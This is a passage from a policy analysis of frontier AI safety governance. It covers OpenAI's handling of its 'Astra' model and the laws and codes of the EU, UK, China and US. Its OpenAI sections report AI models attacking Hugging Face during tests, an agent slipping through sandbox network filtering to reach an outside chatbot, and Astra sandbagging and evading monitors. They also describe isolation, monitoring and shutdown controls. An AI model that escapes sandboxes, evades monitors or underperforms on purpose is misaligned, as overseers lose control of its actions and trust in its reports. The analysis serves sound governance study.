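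OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. It estimated that monitoring a model took roughly 20 percent as much compute as running it.

Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had already found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

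OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. On 1 September, it formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In tests led by experts, it had also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

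Some of OpenAI's evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, had to handle the rest. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had focused on this behaviour when training Astra, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

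OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting access to its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break security restrictions, and most of the findings came from tests in which the model had been instructed to hide. Even so, OpenAI had just made monitoring one of its three main safeguards.

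Less than three weeks later, on 20 September, another model in training, running as an agent, got through a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it, which was about two hours late if the August rule covered this kind of alert.

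OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, a second pause that no capability threshold had triggered. Outsiders can compare the September delay with the 30-minute limit, but they can't tell whether the delay meant OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### Did the general standard help?

On a sympathetic reading, a general standard let OpenAI build safeguards for a threat it had not foreseen. If it had committed to a list of Critical safeguards in April 2025, its staff might have spent August implementing those safeguards instead of responding to what went wrong in July.

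OpenAI had foreseen the threat, which is a problem for this reading. In the 2025 framework, it warned that models with High cyber abilities that could also act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. It listed attacks on its own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical model. It had also named early versions of most of the safeguards it later adopted.

| Safeguard | In the 2025 framework, mostly as examples for High models | In OpenAI's practice by November 2026 |
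|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Limit internet access and use sandboxes | Train frontier models offline, behind several independent barriers |
| Monitoring | Have an AI system supervise agents' actions | Monitor all use of frontier models in research, including their reasoning |
| Intervention | Block an action or ask a person to approve it | Stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene |
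| Testing the barriers | Attack them, and test models on easier versions | Have teams of the strongest models attack them continually |

OpenAI mostly strengthened familiar safeguards, attached numbers to some of them, and applied them to work it had previously left out. It did so after a serious incident, more than a year after writing the general standard. In 2025, OpenAI could easily have written a rule requiring staff to monitor every model with access to tools, and that rule might have done more good in July than the freedom to design something better.

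The case for flexibility is stronger when mistakes need correcting. After the September failure, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers of its network. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own attacking models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A fixed list of controls would have needed repeated changes to keep up. But OpenAI could change its rules quickly because it controlled them, and that would have been equally true if the rules had been specific.

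### How much did the halt clause bind?

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. On 18 August, it said that some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements, and it later said that smaller-scale work was continuing under stricter controls. A plain reading of "halt further development" would require more than this. Fortune, for example, understood the framework to commit OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold.

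OpenAI could reply that until 1 September it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and that by then it had worked out the safeguards. The clause didn't oblige it to publish them. This defence is consistent with the text, but it shows how little the text required. OpenAI decided when Astra became Critical and when its safeguards became adequate, and it announced both decisions on the same day, so it never officially had a Critical model without the safeguards for one.

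In its main announcements about Astra, on 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI did not offer this defence or any other, and it did not mention the halt clause. It said Critical models need stronger safeguards during development, which is the framework's more general requirement. Press coverage concentrated on the pause and on Hugging Face. Critics had already accused OpenAI of ignoring its own commitments when a watchdog group objected in February to the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

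Crossing the threshold triggered more safeguards, though it did not stop work on the model. Hugging Face alone might have led to the two-week pause and most of the isolation work, but OpenAI explicitly linked two measures to its finding about Astra. It applied its strictest security requirements to work on the model and extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

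This partial success may have depended on OpenAI's loose reading of the clause. Karnofsky objected to Anthropic's old policy on the grounds that a drastic consequence discourages a company from admitting that its model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI openly admitted that its model had crossed one, but it had already made the consequence bearable. Requiring a literal halt might have protected people better, or it might have made OpenAI less willing to label its model "Critical".

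OpenAI's clearer failure was not updating the framework first. It had expected to do so before any model became Critical, and it had nearly four weeks between its first warning and the designation. If OpenAI had published even a short statement of what Astra's safeguards had to achieve before the results, outsiders could have judged whether the model met that standard or the company had adjusted it to fit.

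### What OpenAI has written since

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a new version or a written Critical standard. In May it had published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet Californian and European legal requirements. It continued to use the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

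OpenAI has published several partial accounts of its safeguards instead. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, it published *Control Room*, which describes the system behind the 35-second limit. The system can stop a model even if the researcher running it hasn't built in a way to do so, and it stops the model's output if Control Room itself fails. Either feature might have shortened the delay on 20 September.

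The broadest account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring. Outside groups test the most capable models before public release, and after release OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts.

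This fills one gap in the 2025 framework, whose examples barely covered the risks of training and testing a model before anyone uses it. It also makes several concrete claims that readers can check, such as the claim that frontier training takes place offline. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will also stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. But this is an explanatory article, not an amendment to the framework, and "sufficiently minimize" remains the official test.

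The same problem could recur with AI that improves itself. The framework has the same instruction to halt development at the Critical level for that ability, and it again lists no safeguards. Some of the controls built for Astra would also apply, but they address break-ins and unauthorised actions. The main danger OpenAI described for self-improvement was that progress could become too fast for its oversight to keep up.

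On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed safety standards that all leading developers would share. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, points out that OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

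## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China turn general duties into particular measures?

OpenAI wrote the phrase "sufficiently minimize" and then decided for itself when Astra's safeguards met that standard. Governments use equally broad phrases, but they can have someone outside the company decide what those phrases mean. In the European Union, independent experts led the drafting of a code of measures for companies to sign. The British government left the interpretation to its existing regulators. In China, a standards committee turned some of the broad requirements into sample sizes and pass marks.

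### From Article 55 to a list of controls

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the EU's main duties for frontier models in four short clauses. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure adequate cybersecurity. These clauses specify what providers must achieve, but very little about how.

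The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice expands the four clauses into ten commitments. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests understated the model's abilities or somebody gets round the safeguards. Companies therefore still decide what "mitigate" requires, but they have to explain their reasoning to a regulator.

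The Code treats safety and security mitigations differently. Safety mitigations concern how a model behaves and who can use it. The European Commission requires these to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives eight examples, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or giving vetted users access first, but signatories don't have to adopt any of them. Security mitigations protect the weights and the company's systems. An appendix lists 25 security objectives and pairs each with at least one control, which signatories must adopt or match.

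| Subject | Words that state an aim | Words that name a control or a number |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and misbehaviour | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | None required, only examples |
| Intruders on the network | "prevention of unauthorised network access" | "multi-factor authentication", "802.1x authentication" and others |
| Copying of weights | "prevention of unauthorised copying of model parameters to unmanaged devices" | "access management on all devices storing model parameters", with alerts |
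| A model that steals its own weights | "reduction of the risk of model self-exfiltration" | "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation" |
| Quality of testing | "high scientific and technical rigour" | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Incident reports | "without undue delay" | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |

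Schuett and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, with mostly general rules against misuse, more detail on security, and fairly specific rules on reporting. Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's lead drafters, also co-wrote that paper, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation that the advice was right.

Signatories also have limited freedom to choose a Security Goal. They can aim higher, but they must at least defend against "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This closely matches RAND's description of its third-level attacker, a cybercrime syndicate.

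The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than some other model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As better open models appear, older closed models become exempt without anyone rewriting the Code. A threshold based on a fixed score or amount of computation would have gone out of date.

### Alternative measures and the "state of the art"

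A signatory to the Code may replace a listed security control but not the objective behind it, and must use "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". Suppose a developer keeps its encryption keys in a dedicated security device instead of the Trusted Platform Module named in the Code. It would have to show that the device protects stored weights from unauthorised access, but not that the device resembles the module.

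The drafters wanted companies to use this freedom. In the Code's preamble, signatories recognise that a developer who achieves equal or better safety with a more efficient method has advanced the field, and that others should consider adopting the method. This partly answers the usual complaint that specific rules freeze technology. But departing from the list takes more explaining than following it, because the company has to write a justification that the AI Office may not accept. Nervous companies will probably stick to the list, as Black would predict.

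The Code also contains a general principle that becomes more demanding over time. According to its preamble, adequate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what frontier developers accept as the best available method. Signatories must meet the state-of-the-art standard in their frameworks, their tests for dangerous abilities and their estimates of risk.

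This wording stops the companies from setting a low standard by all doing the same thing, as they could if the Code required only best practice. But it doesn't specify where the forefront is, so the AI Office has grounds to ask whether a company's measures reach it but no ready answer. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its automated system was better at finding jailbreaks than human bounty hunters. If that is now the state of the art for testing filters, other signatories may have to build something similar. They could reply that the method is unproven on their own models, or that one company's result doesn't establish a forefront.

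Signatories also agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A developer that installed a weak sandbox could not claim to comply just because the Code mentions "sandboxes". This makes literal compliance less useful as a defence and the Code's specific rules less certain than they look.

In one place the drafters offered certainty instead. Signatories have a vague duty to define who is responsible for managing risk, and the Code presumes that they have fulfilled it if they set up a particular structure, suited to the risks. For instance, a board committee or independent body oversees risk, and at least one executive monitors it without also running research or products. A company can choose another structure but then loses the presumption. European product law uses the same technique on a larger scale.

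### Presumption of conformity for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or acts as a safety component in certain products. These rules cover finished systems with a stated use, while Article 55 covers the general models that such systems can be built on. The rules for high-risk systems are also broad, requiring, for example, "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

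The EU planned for harmonised standards to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once it publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. Without that presumption, the provider has only the text of the law to work from when showing that its system is, for example, appropriately robust.

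Following a harmonised standard is formally voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one may have to pay an outside body to assess its system. Providers can assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use. A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's own substitute for them.

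The standards were not ready in time for the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the duties to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards and the conformity assessment system were ready. Lawmakers set fixed dates instead. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

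In the meantime, a provider of hiring software has no harmonised standard to follow and no high-risk duties to meet, though the AI Act's outright bans and older laws on data protection and discrimination still apply. The EU could have let the general duties start on time and left each provider to work out what "appropriate" meant. It evidently thought this would be worse than having no high-risk duties for another sixteen months, even though the general wording had been law since 2024. A principle may be quick to write, but companies and officials may not be willing to use it until somebody has filled in the details.

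General-purpose models had no harmonised standards either, but their duties went ahead in August 2025 because providers could use the Code instead. The Code gives providers weaker protection than a harmonised standard would, because following it brings no presumption of conformity. Under Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers who use neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta is in this position because it declined to sign the Code, whereas xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta can design its own measures more freely, but it is less certain that the Commission will accept them.

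### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission can also have a model taken off the market, according to 高.

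The AI Office first used the mildest of these powers, sending formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Providers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

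The requests soon focused on the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests to the most advanced providers covered, among other things, whether their models ran in environments they could not break out of. By November, the Commission was also asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

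On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not yet announced a decision on whether any frontier developer's safeguards were inadequate.

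The legal dispute in these cases is over whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over the two incidents, which both happened during tests. But Article 55 also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and signatories to the Code recognise that their duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

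The case for the exemption is probably strongest for OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face incident, which the company did not plan to release. But if all testing were exempt, the duty to mitigate risks from development would cover little. A court may eventually have to reconcile the two provisions. The Code can't do so, however detailed its list of controls, because a voluntary code can't extend the law to a model the law exempts.

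Even if the Code does apply, the list covers the Hugging Face incident only partly. It requires the right control, sandboxes, but as a defence against models that steal their own weights. In July, the models got through the barriers to attack somebody else. A developer with a sandbox adequate against weight theft might argue that it had complied, and the AI Office would have to rely on the general duty to keep systemic risk acceptable. This is a good reason to have both specific and general requirements.

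The strength of the general duty depends on the people who apply it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others complained that the most demanding duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

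### Britain's five principles

The British government set out its approach in March 2023 in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave regulators five principles to apply across the economy:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

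The UK government expected existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to interpret the principles using powers they already had. It did not put the principles into a statute or create an AI regulator, though it said it might later oblige regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. In February 2024 it offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked several of them to publish their plans by the end of April.

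There is a reasonable case for letting existing regulators interpret general principles in their own sectors. "Robustness" means something different in software that reads X-rays and in software that detects bank fraud, and a medicines regulator knows much more about X-rays than a new AI office would. A general principle can also become more exact within one sector. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for instance, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard still describes an outcome rather than a particular measure, but engineers can compare accident rates with it. However, Parliament had to pass a separate statute to make the principle this specific.

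Britain's reliance on existing regulators works badly for developers of frontier models. The medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic product built on such a model, and the financial regulator can question a bank that uses one. Neither is responsible for deciding whether the developer has secured the weights or tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The AI Security Institute studies these questions but cannot order changes. Britain's principle of "safety, security and robustness" is about as broad as Europe's "adequate", and no official body decides what it requires of these companies.

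The UK government elected in July 2024 accepted that there was a gap. In its *Government response on cyber security for AI*, it promised to put binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". By the end of 2025, it had not introduced a bill to do so.

The UK has issued fairly detailed guidance on AI security without legislating. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, covers dangers specific to AI, such as attackers who corrupt training data or hide instructions in text that a model will read. The code is voluntary. The government meant it to become the basis of a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a technical specification based on it a few months later. A developer that ignores the British code does not have to explain why, whereas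 a provider that ignores the EU's Code of Practice must show the Commission some other way of meeting Article 55.

### China's numerical tests

Chinese regulators have gone furthest in turning a general duty into numbers, at least for chatbot output. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid illegal content, discrimination and other harms. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A national technical committee, TC260, set out the details in February 2024 in TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*.

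The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The provider, or an assessor it hires, then runs the following tests.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
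|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keyword lists or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

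A provider also may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider's list of forbidden keywords should have at least 10,000 entries. Users should need no more than four clicks to reach the setting that keeps their conversations out of training data.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, largely carried these tests over. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are formally free to ignore. In practice, a provider must satisfy the authorities to register, and the standard describes what the authorities look for.

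The last two tests in the table work well as a pair. A developer could pass the first with a model that refused to discuss anything political, but the second limits unnecessary refusals and includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, health, and gender. The model must therefore distinguish between questions rather than refuse whole topics. Neither the EU's Code nor the company frameworks described earlier set a numerical limit on unnecessary refusals.

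Numerical thresholds are also practical for China because its regulator has many services to check. An official can check a pass rate without deciding what a "robust" safeguard is, and 346 generative AI services had registered with the national internet regulator by the end of March 2025. Kaplow argues that rules are worthwhile when officials apply them often. His argument fits China's registration system much better than it fits the 5 to 15 providers that the EU's drafters had in mind.

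The pass rates count all failures equally, so an answer that insults an ethnic group lowers the score as much as one that helps a terrorist. A model can also fail completely on one subject and still pass. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. If it has 2,000 questions in all and exactly 50 concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on terrorism. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably would lose only 2.5 percentage points, and the standard allows it to lose 10.

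The tests also measure a single answer to a prepared question, while an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording may refuse similar ones, but attackers also learn from their failures. The EU's phrase "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" is much vaguer than a 95 percent refusal rate, but it addresses the problem of attackers who keep trying.

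Another weakness is that the provider writes the question bank. The standard sets how many questions the bank needs and which subjects they must cover, but not how hard they must be, so two models with the same score may have taken tests of quite different difficulty.

### What China leaves general

The general provisions of the same document, TC260-003, tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that someone will use a model to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. They set no test, threshold or safeguard for any of this. China's regulators were exact about chatbot answers because they had years of experience in controlling online content. They had no comparable experience with models that might help build a weapon, so they relied on a general principle,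 as other regulators did.

Later Chinese documents describe these dangers more fully. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the national internet regulator, discusses loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risks by how a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It calls for humans to keep ultimate control, but it doesn't specify which test results would put a model in the highest grade or which safeguards would then be compulsory.

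The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, comes closer to the Western if-then form. It proposes "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The Laboratory tested recent models and placed them all in the green or yellow zones. The framework gives developers a method, but it is voluntary, and a developer that adopts it would make most of the judgments itself.

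### Certainty, adaptability and interpretation

| Regime | How certain a developer can be | How easily the requirement adapts | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | Moderate on security, low on misuse | Well: developers can substitute controls, and "state of the art" moves | The developer first, then the AI Office, and finally the EU's courts |
| EU, high-risk systems | High once standards exist, low before then | Less well: the details depend on published standards | Standards bodies, then providers and national authorities |
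| UK principles | Low for frontier developers | Very well, because they fix almost nothing | Sector regulators, with none responsible for frontier developers as such |
| China, chatbot content | High on the numerical tests | Partly: providers can add questions and keywords, but the pass marks stay put | The standards committee in advance, then officials at registration |
| China, frontier risks | Low | Very well, for the same reason as in the UK | Mostly the developer |

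The table shows a trade-off between certainty and adaptability, but a less strict one than might be expected. The EU's security controls are specific enough to inspect, but a company can replace them if it explains its choice to the AI Office. This depends on officials who can tell a good substitute from a bad one. China's content tests need less expertise during inspection because the committee did more of the work beforehand. Britain needs as much expertise as the EU, but it hasn't given anyone both the expertise and the power to use it on frontier models.

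All three would have difficulty dealing with a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. The European Commission is still working out whether its law covers a model under test. Britain's five principles would give no regulator a clear mandate to investigate the developer. China's numerical tests cover only the data that goes into a public service and the answers it gives, so a company's public chatbot could pass them all while an unreleased model was breaking out of a sandbox.

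## How much do American laws and proposals prescribe?

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. The states have written most of the law, and California has led them. Its legislature first passed a bill that combined a general duty of care with a few specific controls. After the governor vetoed it, legislators passed a law that mainly requires developers to follow plans they write themselves. After the incidents of summer 2026, members of Congress, campaigners and several developers proposed writing more of the detail into law.

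### The vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Its central requirement was a general principle, that developers take reasonable care to keep a model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model while the risk remained unreasonable. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in American negligence law, where judges and juries decide after an accident what a sensible person would have done. The bill listed factors for them to consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors.

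The drafters added several duties that were more definite. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build the capability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of the model and any copies the developer controlled. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

The shutdown capability was the closest thing in the bill to a specific safeguard, because an inspector could have asked for a demonstration. But the drafters set no time limit, so lawyers could have argued over whether the two and a half hours OpenAI took to end a training run in September 2026 counted as prompt. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, described the bill as imposing "strict mandates", which fits the shutdown rule and the deadlines but not the duty of care.

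Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model for high-risk decisions or trivial ones. He wanted a law that rested on better evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

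His first complaint was about which models the bill covered, not its safeguards. Yet a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main change was how much the law demanded of developers above that threshold.

### A law that enforces the developer's own plan

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models used only internally. Developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those internal risks every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

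Legislators left out the shutdown capability, the compulsory audit and the duty to keep risk reasonable. The reporting deadlines are specific rules and the framework is a process requirement, but the law contains no principle that a court could use to decide how safe a model must be. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes this its main complaint, objecting that no law requires a developer's practices to adequately address the risks. That is a fair description of American statutes, though Europe's Article 55 does contain such a duty.

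California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer reports an incident late, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty once the company writes it into its framework, but the state can enforce only what the wording requires.

Suppose two developers have identical security, but one writes that it reviews access to its weights every six months and the other writes that it reviews access "as appropriate". If both go a year without a review, only the first has clearly broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to adopt the vaguer wording.

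An early dispute involved this kind of ambiguity. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High cyber abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods.

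Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI's companion document of May 2026 uses headings much like those of Europe's Code, from identifying systemic risks to allocating responsibility for them. There are innocent reasons to write a separate document, since regulators want their questions answered in order, but it also lets a company promise less to the state than to the public.

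A developer can also cover every required subject without making anyone safer. METR (2025) released a template framework, with sample language and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Developers have some reasons to avoid vagueness. The ban on misleading statements makes it risky to describe weak controls in flattering terms, and a company may want a reputation for candour. The fines are also small enough that a developer risks little by being specific. A fine of one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, while the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent. If legislators raised the fines without requiring more detail, developers would probably write vaguer frameworks.

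### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a principle much like SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

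| Text | How safe a model must be | What the developer must plan or document | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety protocol, annual outside audit | Shutdown capability; incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Not stated | Published framework, summaries of internal risks | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
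| RAISE Act, as passed | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety protocol | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not stated | Published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |

New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Its ordinary reporting deadline is much shorter, and its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. If the state staffs that office well, the office could acquire the expertise needed to apply a vague standard.

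*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described bills then before the Illinois and New York legislatures that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. The Illinois proposal was more demanding than the law California eventually passed. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law based, like California's, on published safety frameworks.

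### Trust but verify

Newsom commissioned the California report in the month of the veto and chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead it. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it under their direction, took no position on any particular bill and proposed an approach they called "trust but verify".

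Developers know far more than governments about how models work and fail, and they disclose it unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue that legislators should begin by making developers publish what they know. Outsiders should be able to check those claims, which requires legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models. Reports of harm after release would then show where existing law falls short. Bommasani and colleagues accept that compute thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and they want officials to be able to replace compute with another measure as well as change the threshold's value.

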